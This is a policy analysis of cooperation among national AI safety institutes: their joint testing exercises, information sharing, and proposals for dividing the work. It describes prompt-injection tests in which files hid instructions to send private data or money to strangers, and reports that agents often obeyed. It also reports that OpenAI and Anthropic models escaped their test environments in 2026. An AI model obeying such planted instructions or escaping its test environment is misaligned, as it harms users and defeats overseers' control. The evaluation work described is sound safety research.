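In the second strand, the UK tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, using the public benchmark Cybench and an internal benchmark that France supplied. The French tests contained 13,000 prompts, each of which the UK ran ten times. Members agreed on prompts in advance and used the British software Inspect, so they had much less reconciling to do than after the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

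The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on hacking. (The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists Japan as a leader, but the full evaluation report does not.)

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first strand. The testers assembled 158 tasks in English, which members translated into eight other languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so an agent that obeyed did no real damage. One of the two agents used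 a closed model, which the members did not name, and there is no sign that it was unreleased.

The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of tasks in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In the language with the highest pass rate, one agent passed about 57% of tasks and the other about 35%. The automated judges did worse than before, disagreeing with people on about 23% and 28% of cases on average. Members concluded that judge models could not yet replace human reviewers in agent testing, and that testers should examine each step an agent takes as well as its final result.

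In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office each ran tests on two open models. They allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task, so one run of Cybench's 40 tasks could use up to a billion tokens per model. With a limit of five million, the models solved almost no additional tasks. The participants advised testing several limits first and warned that stronger models might behave differently. The UK institute later found tasks that newer models could solve only with at least ten million tokens.

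### Who did the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises, and the table draws on it. The report on the pilot names only the pilot's three leaders, so the other members' roles are unknown.

| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
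| United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Commented on the analysis | Absent |
| Japan | Not named | Co-led and ran tests | Translated and reviewed |
| Australia | Not named | Ran tests | Ran tests |
| France | Not named | Supplied a benchmark, reviewed | Wrote tasks and ran tests |
| Korea | Not named | Translated and reviewed | Ran tests |
| European Union | Not named | Commented on the analysis | Ran tests |
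| Canada | Not named | Translated and reviewed | Translated and reviewed |
| Kenya | Not named | Reviewed | Wrote tasks, translated and reviewed |

The US went from leading the joint work to being absent from it within eight months. The EU AI Office, the network's only regulator, moved from commenting to running tests. In the July 2025 exercise it worked alongside institutes whose testing is voluntary, though its own powers over general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. Legal powers do not explain which members did the most, since the two most active, Singapore and the UK, could not compel a company to do anything.

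Money explains only part of the pattern. Canada is rich but, like Kenya, has no recorded test runs. Canada may have preferred language work, which suits an institute that mainly funds research. Adan and colleagues caution that published reports may cover the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, so a missing entry does not prove that a member did nothing.

Kenya contributed ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and designed the scoring. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were therefore well placed to notice the errors but did not control the scoring system that made them. Adan and colleagues suggest that each participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would slow the next exercise and require Kenya to find computing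 power, but more members could then repeat a test on their own.

### Since July 2025, tests in pairs

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by October 2026. In January 2026, Korea and Singapore reported a test of their own of whether agents leak sensitive data during routine office and customer-service work. Each institute ran the same 11 scenarios ten times on each of three unnamed models, for 660 runs in all.

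Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model completed a task both correctly and safely in 40% of Singapore's runs but only 8% of Korea's. The two institutes had agreed on the tasks and the main settings. They attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups, including the software that surrounds the model and lets it act as an agent. Both still ranked the three models in the same order. For agents at least, a partner can trust another institute's ranking of models more than its absolute scores.

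The UK and US institutes also worked as a pair to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The whole network could in principle have tested it together, since anyone would soon be able to download the model. But the two institutes finished within a week of its release, while the network's second exercise had required translations, reviews and discussions among ten members.

### Unreleased models and confidential results

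The UK and the US are the only members known to have worked together on unreleased models. According to the AI Security Institute, the UK institute had begun joint testing with its American counterpart by autumn 2024, under their April 2024 agreement. The UK institute had already sent the Americans its evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described about a year of work with both institutes. CyberScoop reports that the companies gave government researchers access to models, classifiers (the filters that detect forbidden requests) and training data. Besides technical skill, such access requires that developers trust each institute with their secrets and that each government approve what the other receives. Even this pair's cooperation is fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British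 testers.

The whole network has shared some unpublished material, including France's hacking benchmark and the code and logs from the pilot, but all of it concerned tests of public models. Even though the models were public, the members concealed which model had produced which result in the second exercise and did not name the models at all in the third, so readers of those reports can learn from the methods but cannot tell which product to avoid.

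Members have arranged further sharing through bilateral agreements. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on good practice and share research findings, according to the AI Security Institute. It is unclear from the short public description whether these findings would include warnings about unreleased models or only material such as draft papers.

### Accepting findings and acting on them

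No member is known to have committed to accepting another's findings. Under such a commitment, Canada, for example, would treat a Korean test of a model's hacking skill as if its own institute had run it. The network has also avoided judging in its joint work whether systems are safe. In their account of the February 2025 exercise, the members warn readers not to take the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release, and the 2026 guidance leaves out the interpretation of results.

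The institutes do not accept one another's test results, which burdens developers. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, warns that companies could face overlapping tests and fragmented standards if every government develops its own. The network's common methods reduce this risk a little. Companies would benefit much more if several countries accepted one institute's result, but those governments would first have to agree on how much danger a test must reveal before the result matters.

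After models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026, the European Commission sent its own requests for information, but the network issued no known joint warning or demand. The network's published plan after the Seoul meeting was to agree on further best practices, particularly for agents.

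## Do unequal mandates explain the limits, or do politics and secrecy?

Unequal mandates explain some of the limits on joint work, but secrecy and unequal access to models explain more. American politics explains some of the sudden changes. The network's members have never tested an unreleased model as a network, have announced no network-wide test since July 2025, and do not rely on one another's findings. Each possible cause of these limits should leave a different pattern.

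| Possible cause | What to expect if it were decisive |
|---|---|
| Legal power | The EU AI Office leads joint tests, and members without compulsory powers cooperate easily with each other |
| Money and staff | The best-funded institutes lead, and the US center is marginal |
| Access to models | Members test public models together, and only those with early access cooperate on unreleased ones |
| Changes of government | Cooperation rises and falls with elections |
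| Commercial secrecy and national security | Members share general methods but keep sensitive results to themselves, whoever is in power |

### Legal power and money

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers in the network but has not led a joint test. Adan and colleagues coded each member's part in the three exercises, separating test design from execution. They describe the Office's part in July 2025 as "execution without design" because it ran tests that others had designed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) credits the Office with "deep technical expertise" and describes its part as a contribution.

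Legal power could also hold back cooperation if other institutes avoided a regulator that might use their findings against a company. The Office's main powers took effect in August 2026, more than a year after the latest network-wide test, so they could have stopped the tests only if members worried about them well in advance. Legal differences also can't explain why the other nine members share so little among themselves. None of their institutes can force a developer to hand over a model, yet only the UK and the US have a known history of joint work on unreleased models.

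Money is a better explanation. Among the four members with known or estimated budgets, the UK has the most money and led all three tests, the US has the second most and led one, and Canada and Australia led none. But the pattern does not hold between Canada and Australia. Australia ran models in both 2025 exercises before its government had announced an institute, while Canada has no recorded test runs, although it had already promised C$50 million for its institute.

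Money has not decided the US center's role in cooperation. Despite its small budget, the center helped lead the pilot, in which it ran a 14-language knowledge test, and it worked with the UK institute on unreleased models. Its regular funding has stayed at $10 million for three years, during which it went from leading the joint work to being absent and then to hosting the San Diego meeting. A constant budget cannot explain those changes. Staff losses might explain some of them, since the Trump administration was planning deep cuts at the center's parent agency in February 2025, when the center only commented on the joint work.

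Owning the testing software seems to be a better guide to leadership. Singapore and the UK led every exercise, and each had built its own platform, Project Moonshot in Singapore (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and Inspect in the UK. Bucknall and colleagues note that the network used both in its pilot. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. But an institute may build software because it wants to lead, so the software could be as much a sign of ambition as a cause of leadership.

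### Access to models

Unequal access fits the history of joint testing well. None of the three network-wide exercises appears to have used an unreleased model, and the only two institutes that cooperated on unreleased models were the two with early access to them.

Access does not explain why the network stopped testing public models, or why no government has committed to accepting another's test of one. Open-weight models became much stronger in 2026, but the ten members did not test one together. The UK and the US assessed Kimi K3 as a pair.

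Access also depends partly on the other causes. Developers value the UK institute's tests because the institute has skilled staff and the money to keep them, but the American government can still interrupt its access. An explanation based on access therefore has to include the politics of the developers' home country.

### Changes of government

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, gives a political explanation. It argues that the network "has frayed" because the US withdrew from joint testing commitments, and calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". The timing partly supports this. The US helped lead the pilot under President Biden, had a minor role in the exercise published a month after Trump took office, and was absent in July 2025, weeks after Howard Lutnick rewrote the center's mandate.

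However, the same administration hosted the network in December 2025, helped write its shared advice on testing and assessed Kimi K3 with the British in July 2026. Its cooperation is better described as selective than nominal, because it cooperates where it can influence testing methods or study Chinese models and is much more guarded about unreleased American ones. CAISI had described the network as a place to advocate for US interests, which gives an administration sceptical of international rules a reason to stay.

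Policy can change without an election. The Trump administration asked for models to be withheld from the UK institute, then reversed the request within a few weeks. On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

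Elections outside the US have had less visible effects. Korea's presidency passed to the rival party in June 2025, and its institute later tested AI agents with Singapore's. Politics matters most in the US because most of the leading developers are there. A new government in Australia or Kenya could change its own institute's work, but it could not end other institutes' access to the most advanced models.

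### Secrecy among friends

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rival powers, such as the US and China, could safely do together. They consider four dangers:

- the work might make AI more capable everywhere;
- it might help the rival catch up;
- it might reveal secrets unrelated to AI, such as weaknesses in a power grid;
- it might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

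They conclude that shared protocols and research on verifying claims about an AI system are easier to cooperate on than testing infrastructure or evaluations.

Shared protocols carry little risk because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Evaluations are riskier because testers need techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and a partner could use those techniques to improve its own models. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to build that skill measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

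The network's members are mostly friendly governments, but their work has followed much the same order. They agreed on principles and wrote testing guidance, while their joint tests kept to less sensitive material. The tests covered mathematics, reading, languages, fraud, privacy and hacking, and the hacking tests used released models and largely public tasks. None of the three exercises measured whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although the British, Korean and Australian institutes all count this among their main concerns.

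Money could explain part of that gap, since laboratory trials with volunteers are expensive and few members employ weapons specialists. But a set of written questions is cheap to run, and a member that has one could easily share it with the others. Secrecy is the more likely reason this has not happened in a joint exercise. A bigger budget for Canada or a change in the EU's legal powers would not make such questions safe to circulate among ten governments.

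### A proposal for what to share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests how the two best-placed institutes could decide what to tell the rest of the network, and argues that sharing is in their own interest. Common standards would spare their countries' companies conflicting demands and give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness would earn the two institutes credibility, and better-informed partners could take on some of the research.

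Thurnherr names two main risks. Companies that lose trust in an institute may stop giving it information, especially if the law doesn't require it. Leaks could help rival states or criminals, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether safety research would also make models more capable.

To weigh these risks, Thurnherr asks whether information that would be useful to share could include a company's sensitive property, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, the institute should share the information with the whole network. If either answer is yes, it should withhold the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Unclear cases depend on domestic priorities.

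Applied to common kinds of information, the questions produce three tiers:

| Tier | Information | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | The network published testing guidance and members shared software, but they announced no common definition of an incident |
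| "Gray Area" | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, results published after a model's release | The UK published some results, the US center paused its reports on models under review, and joint reports often left out models' names |
| "High Trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on developers | Only the UK and the US are publicly known to have cooperated on unreleased models |

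The events of 2026 mostly fit this ordering, as members shared more of what Thurnherr considered safe and little of what Thurnherr would have kept back. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Thurnherr was giving advice rather than making predictions and already knew some of what the institutes were doing. For example, the UK had released Inspect, the paper's example of software worth sharing, in 2024.

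The lack of an agreed definition of an AI incident is harder to excuse. Thurnherr thought that agreeing on one would take little effort and could make a later international reporting system easier to build. A shared definition would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their test environments. Members could have agreed on what counts as an escape without revealing anything about the models.

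The events also exposed weaknesses in the proposal. Its tiers depend on a model's release date, so the same test result is "High Trust" the day before release and "Gray Area" the day after. Anthropic gave some of its strongest models of 2026 only to selected partners, so it is unclear when, or whether, results about those models would become easier to share.

Thurnherr also treats the UK and the US as similarly privileged because both have frontier developers. The September dispute showed that the British institute's privilege partly depends on American consent. In the paper, the institutes decide what to pass on, but in the dispute a White House office asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US officials had tested them. Thurnherr did warn that the two institutes might lose their information advantage and that the framework would need frequent revision.

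The paper also suggests that goodwill from companies would matter less if an institute could compel them to share information. The EU's experience suggests that this power would not make sharing with foreign partners easier, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand company documents but also obliges it to keep them confidential. A British law giving the UK institute similar powers would probably impose a similar duty.

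One of Thurnherr's minor concerns deserves more attention now that so many testers use Inspect. If every institute adopts the same methods, creating what the paper calls a research "monoculture", they may all make the same mistakes. The network's pilot shows why some duplication is useful. The institutes found faults in how they extracted answers only because three of them had run the same mathematics test separately and got different scores.

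### Britain, Canada and the value of trust

On 13 October 2026, a day after Narayan's announcement, Britain and Canada renewed the AI security partnership they had first announced in May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will develop compatible security standards, improve the exchange of information and hold regular discussions about frontier models and how to test them. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

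Sensitive reports can travel through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which have shared intelligence for decades. Their governments have secure communications, cleared staff and rules for handling each other's secrets, all of which the AI network lacks. Four of the five belong to the network, but its other members (Japan, Korea, Singapore, France, Kenya and the EU) would need other arrangements to receive the same material.

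The partnership between Britain and Canada suggests that trust matters more than having similar institutes. Britain's institute tests unreleased models, while Canada's mostly pays for outside research on a much smaller budget. If similarity mattered more, Korea's institute, which concentrates on testing, would be a more natural partner for Britain.

Still, the evidence is thin. The announcement only describes intentions, such as "exploring" coordinated evaluations. It does not promise Canada access to unreleased models, which the British could not give without the developers' consent. The governments also share political aims, which could have produced the agreement as easily as trust. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had signed a call for control of frontier models launched at the UN in September, and Andy Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency.

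The two institutes also both lack the power to compel a developer to do anything, so their partnership cannot show that trust would overcome a difference in legal authority. An agreement between the UK institute and the EU AI Office to exchange sensitive results would be much better evidence.

The UK and the US are the clearest counter-example to trust as the main explanation. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes. Their institutes test by consent, have had a joint testing agreement since 2024, and had already worked together on several models. None of this prevented the White House's request in September. The testers may have trusted each other throughout, but they did not make the decision.

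Singapore and Korea tested AI agents together even though they share no intelligence alliance and their institutes differ. Singapore's is a university centre, while Korea's is a state body under a ministry that can investigate companies. The tests used invented office tasks, which revealed no state secrets. Trust like that among the Five Eyes seems necessary only for more sensitive work.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

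Ten members and two years of history are enough to reject the idea that legal power or money alone decides who cooperates, since that takes only one clear exception, but too little to measure how much each cause contributes. Adan and colleagues have 29 records of members taking part in an exercise, but the members' roles are known in only 22 of them because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders. In those 22 records, the same two institutes lead every time.

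The network also has only one regulator, the EU AI Office, which may have played a modest part because of its legal position, or because it was still hiring evaluators and had other work. The US case is equally hard to interpret because the country has most of the leading developers, a poorly funded institute and a government that changed between the first exercise and the second. Its absence in July 2025 could have come from a political decision, a shortage of staff or both. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from published reports whether a member chose its role, and they plan to interview participants to find out.

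Even a single event can be hard to assign to one cause. Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 looked like the company's own choice when Ruberry (2026) reported it on 9 September in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. It looked political two weeks later, when the White House's request became public. *Signals in the Noise* attributes the limits of international coordination to "sovereignty and power asymmetries", which is probably right but covers nearly all the possible causes.

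New events could help separate these explanations. The EU AI Office's powers are now in force, so if the network runs another joint test with it, the other institutes' willingness to share material with the Office will show whether they fear a regulator. If Congress doubles the US center's budget while the Trump administration is still in office, any increase in the center's joint work will be easier to attribute to money.

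## Could the institutes divide the work among themselves?

The institutes could divide much more of their work than they do. Several think tanks proposed ways to do this in 2024, most of them shortly before the network's first meeting, but the network has never announced a division of labour. Its members have specialised anyway, mainly because each government gave its institute a different job. A deliberate plan would save money on tests that governments are willing to share, but it would not give anyone access to unreleased models, and governments would still do their most sensitive work themselves.

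### The proposals

In October 2024, CSIS warned that members were sharing responsibilities equally by default, which could push small institutes to contribute before they were ready. It preferred to divide the work by comparative advantage, giving each institute tasks that suited its expertise, staff and money. The American, British and Singaporean institutes would carry more of the load, while members such as Kenya and Australia would take on narrower tasks, which CSIS thought it too early to specify. Members that contributed more would get a greater say in running the network, which CSIS expected to put the US and the UK in charge.

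When CSIS wrote, most established institutes had about $10 million a year and 20 to 30 staff, though the UK was already an exception. The differences have since grown, which strengthens the case for dividing the work by comparative advantage. But CSIS also wanted Washington to earn the leadership by paying for it, and Congress has kept the US center's regular funding at $10 million.

*Safer together*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, sets out a plan by the Future Society, a policy nonprofit, to divide the work by theme. Some institutes might concentrate on responding to incidents and others on technical evaluations. Members would recognise one another's results, so a developer would not have to repeat the same test in ten countries. A secretariat would coordinate the work, and the Future Society compared three ways to set one up:

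- Members could take turns, as the G7 countries do, but each handover would risk changing priorities and losing experience.
- One country could host it permanently, but other members might suspect bias.
- An international organisation such as the OECD could host it, but its procedures might be slow and companies might hesitate to share models.

In practice, the network comes closest to taking turns, since the US was its first chair and the UK is coordinating it in 2026. It has no known secretariat to carry work from one coordinator to the next.

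*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published by the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a more formal design. Countries with established institutes would be core members, who could vote and lead working groups. Countries new to the subject would be associates, who could join the groups but not vote. Companies, universities and other governments could be observers. Members would join working groups according to their expertise, and a group might last indefinitely or only long enough to build one evaluation. The UK and the US would have permanent seats in a small secretariat, and one to three other core members would serve in rotation.

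This design also includes joint funding to pay for the secretariat and help poorer members take part. But its rules would have given Kenya, and probably Australia, a lower rank than they received a few weeks later. The permanent American seat would also have looked odd by July 2025, when the US took no part in the network's largest joint test.

*AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop on the institutes' roles held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Participants divided the work by function. Institutes could evaluate models, develop standards or coordinate outside testers, and the network might coordinate these efforts internationally. Participants also discussed regional institutes, which would spare small countries from founding their own.

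Two related papers cover how to divide the work between governments and private organisations. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on how nine other industries monitor firms. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers skill, access to information and conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest matter between countries too. Korea's institute works under a ministry that promotes Korean models, so another member would be a more credible tester of those models.

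The Centre for Future Generations suggested dividing the work by legal role, with the EU AI Office concentrating on enforcing the law and a new body, perhaps a "CERN for AI" (named after the European particle-physics laboratory), taking on risk assessment and safety research. The Centre doubted that the Office could easily win companies' trust while policing them. It expected the UK to lead the network because of its early start, funding and the staff it had attracted.

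The EU would struggle to separate evaluation from regulation completely, because the Commission needs evaluations to justify some of its demands on developers. The Commission has built an evaluation unit inside its AI Office.

More recent proposals assign work by region or research subject. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum under the African Union. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated institute or office anywhere on the continent, including in Kenya, in August 2025. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the UK institute become a research hub for one or two neglected subjects, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. It would work with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. They advised it against becoming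 a research funder, which Canada's institute already is.

### What sharing could save: an invented example

The costs in this example are invented. Ten institutes each want the same four test suites, covering hacking, biological weapons, fraud and escape from human control. Building a suite costs $5 million, and checking another institute's suite costs $0.5 million.

| What the institutes do | Calculation, in millions | Total | Saving |
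|---|---|---|---|
| Each builds all four suites | 10 × 4 × $5 | $200 million | None |
| One builds each suite and the other nine check it | (4 × $5) + (4 × 9 × $0.5) | $38 million | $162 million |
| As above, but an institute with better access has to rebuild two suites, and the others check them again | $38 + (2 × $5) + (2 × 9 × $0.5) | $57 million | $143 million |
| Three institutes that built nothing check all four suites, reject them and build their own | $38 + (3 × 4 × $5) | $98 million | $102 million |
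| Every institute rejects every suite it did not build | $38 + (4 × 9 × $5) | $218 million | $18 million lost |

In the third row, the builders of two suites cannot get new models before release. They adjust their tests on older models, and the newest models solve nearly every task, so the scores no longer show how capable those models are. Rebuilding the suites costs fairly little but takes months, and by then the developers may have released the models.

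Mistrust costs far more, because each institute that checks all four suites and then builds its own adds $20 million to the bill. If they all did this, they would spend more than if they had never tried to cooperate, since they would also have paid for the checks. The saving therefore depends on The Future Society's mutual recognition, which no member is known to have committed to.

The costs are also uneven. An institute that builds one suite and checks three spends $6.5 million, while one that only checks spends $2 million, so every institute would rather let another institute build the suites. A common fund could correct this by charging each member $3.8 million. This supports the joint funding in the 2024 design by Adan and colleagues, although the network has not announced such a fund.

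The $200 million in the first row overstates the saving in one respect, because most members would never spend the $20 million it would cost each institute to build four suites. That is twice the US center's regular yearly budget and nearly three years of Canada's average funding. Without sharing, most members would go without some of the tests, so they would mainly gain wider coverage.

### Specialisation without a plan

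By late 2026 the members were already doing different work. The UK supplied the testing software Inspect and led the joint work on hacking. Singapore led the tests in different languages, Japan wrote manuals, and Canada paid for university research. The US center compared Chinese models with American ones. The EU enforced its own law.

Nobody assigned most of these roles. According to NIST, members agreed on four priorities at the network's launch: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting tests, and inclusion and information sharing. All members shared these priorities, and they had yet to discuss a roadmap. A month before the launch, CSIS had listed Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot as existing products. The American interest in Chinese models came from Howard Lutnick and the White House, and the EU's role came from the AI Act.

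The members did plan some smaller pieces of work. They chose leaders for each strand of the joint tests, and in 2026 the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper on a question the network had left open. The Cabinet Office describes the renewed partnership between Britain and Canada as combining Canadian AI research with British expertise in testing and evaluation. This is close to what CSIS had in mind, though only for two countries.

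This kind of specialisation leaves gaps. No member has taken the lead on joint tests for chemical and biological weapons, on a shared definition of an AI incident, or on how to interpret tests, although interpretation was one of the network's original priorities.

### Objections and replies

*Safer together* itself warns that institutes could suffer serious harm if they rely on one another in critical areas and a political shift or diplomatic quarrel ends the cooperation. If the other members had relied on the UK institute to test every new American model for hacking skill, the White House's request in September 2026 would have cut them all off at once.

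The usual remedy is a second supplier. In the invented example, having another institute build its own version of each suite would add at most $20 million, bringing the total to $58 million, still less than a third of the cost of working separately. Two versions would also help members find mistakes, as duplicate runs did in the network's first joint test. Publishing the code helps too, because other institutes could keep using Inspect if Britain stopped maintaining it. A second supplier is less useful for early access, since the UK and the US depend on the same few developers.

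An institute that takes all its tests from abroad may lose the people who would notice a bad one. Its government would still need someone to explain what a foreign result means for the country's hospitals or power grid. Good engineers might also avoid an employer that only checks other people's work.

Checking is skilled work if the checkers run the tests themselves, and institutes could take turns building the tests. CSIS expected roles to shift as institutes matured. Staff exchanges, which Britain and Canada have said they will explore, would let a small institute's testers gain experience in a larger one. These replies are reasonable, but acting on them would reduce the effort saved by dividing the work. For example, a member that builds a test suite in order to learn will probably take longer than one that already knows how.

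**Small members confined to language testing.** This objection is strongest for Kenya, which has contributed mostly translation, review and a few tasks about fraud to the network's joint tests. Segun and colleagues argue that African researchers and governments have had little influence on the global safety agenda. Under CSIS's rule, which ties influence to contribution, a country with little money would also have little say. An associate in the tiered design would have no vote.

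Language testing need not be a minor job. Singapore led the network's multilingual tests and is one of its two most active members. The automated judges made many of their mistakes outside English, so a good test in Kiswahili could change what developers know about their models. Segun and colleagues also want tests in African languages, but as part of an institute with its own agenda, which would include risks such as election deepfakes and lost jobs. The importance of Kenya's role depends on whether it also controls the scoring, which it did not in 2025. For that, someone would have to pay for its staff and computing time.

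Governments will not delegate all their testing, and supporters of a division of labour mostly accept this. Adan and colleagues suggested that institutes should share methods for testing national security risks only with partners that already exchange intelligence and have suitable security. They also advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. Companies might not want to share secrets with a group that includes a regulator. The network has no way to press them, whereas the British and American governments have some influence over companies based in their countries.

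If the ten institutes in the example refused to share the biological weapons suite, ten separate versions would cost $50 million, and the three shared suites would cost $28.5 million. The total of $78.5 million is about twice the cost of sharing everything, but well under half the cost of sharing nothing. In practice, several members would have no biological weapons suite and would have to trust an ally's warning without seeing the test behind it.

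### The middle powers in 2026

Middle powers are countries with money and technical skill but much less influence over AI than the United States or China. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as countries the UK would work with on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall said many governments were interested in the UK institute's evaluation of Mythos. ADS Advance's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) reports that British and Australian ministers met in Canberra in May and agreed that their institutes would track frontier developments together, including the use of AI in cyberattacks and cyber defence. In June Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argued that middle powers were falling behind as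 AI capabilities made another leap, and needed to assess their security options.

Canada took the lead in September. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, convened a meeting of "like-minded ministers" on 18 September to strengthen cooperation on AI safety, according to the Cabinet Office, which did not list the participants. On 22 September Solomon said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The same day, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI in a joint statement at the UN General Assembly, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

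Two days later the White House's request about British testing became public, which probably made the case for cooperation more persuasive. In October Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it.

The G7 would be poorly suited to hosting a middle-power institute. The United States is a member, while Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya are not. The new organisation would therefore include the government that caused the September dispute and leave out one of the network's two most active testers. A group open to all the middle powers would have much the same members as the existing network without the US. It could also recruit new testers, since CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil and Israel have set up their own institutes.

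Such a group could do much without American permission. Its members could test open-weight models, build shared test suites and recognise one another's results. They could also combine the EU's legal powers with the skills of other institutes. Canadian or Australian specialists, for example, might help the Commission evaluate a model on the European market. European confidentiality rules would still apply to the results, so the visiting experts could not freely share them with their own institutes.

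The group would have much less influence over unreleased American models. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its 2027 G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but needs the US and China on board. Many middle powers also still look to Washington first. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply chain initiative with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France. Brookings thinks middle powers fall back on such arrangements because they have not built a complementary framework of their own.

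The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* describes a more ambitious proposal from Oxford researchers, an international consortium in which Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea would develop advanced AI together, following the examples of CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. If it succeeded, their institutes would have a strong model to test that no American official could withhold. The project would take years and far more money than the institutes have. The governments would also be testing a model they had paid for, a conflict of interest that Korea's institute already has with Korean models.
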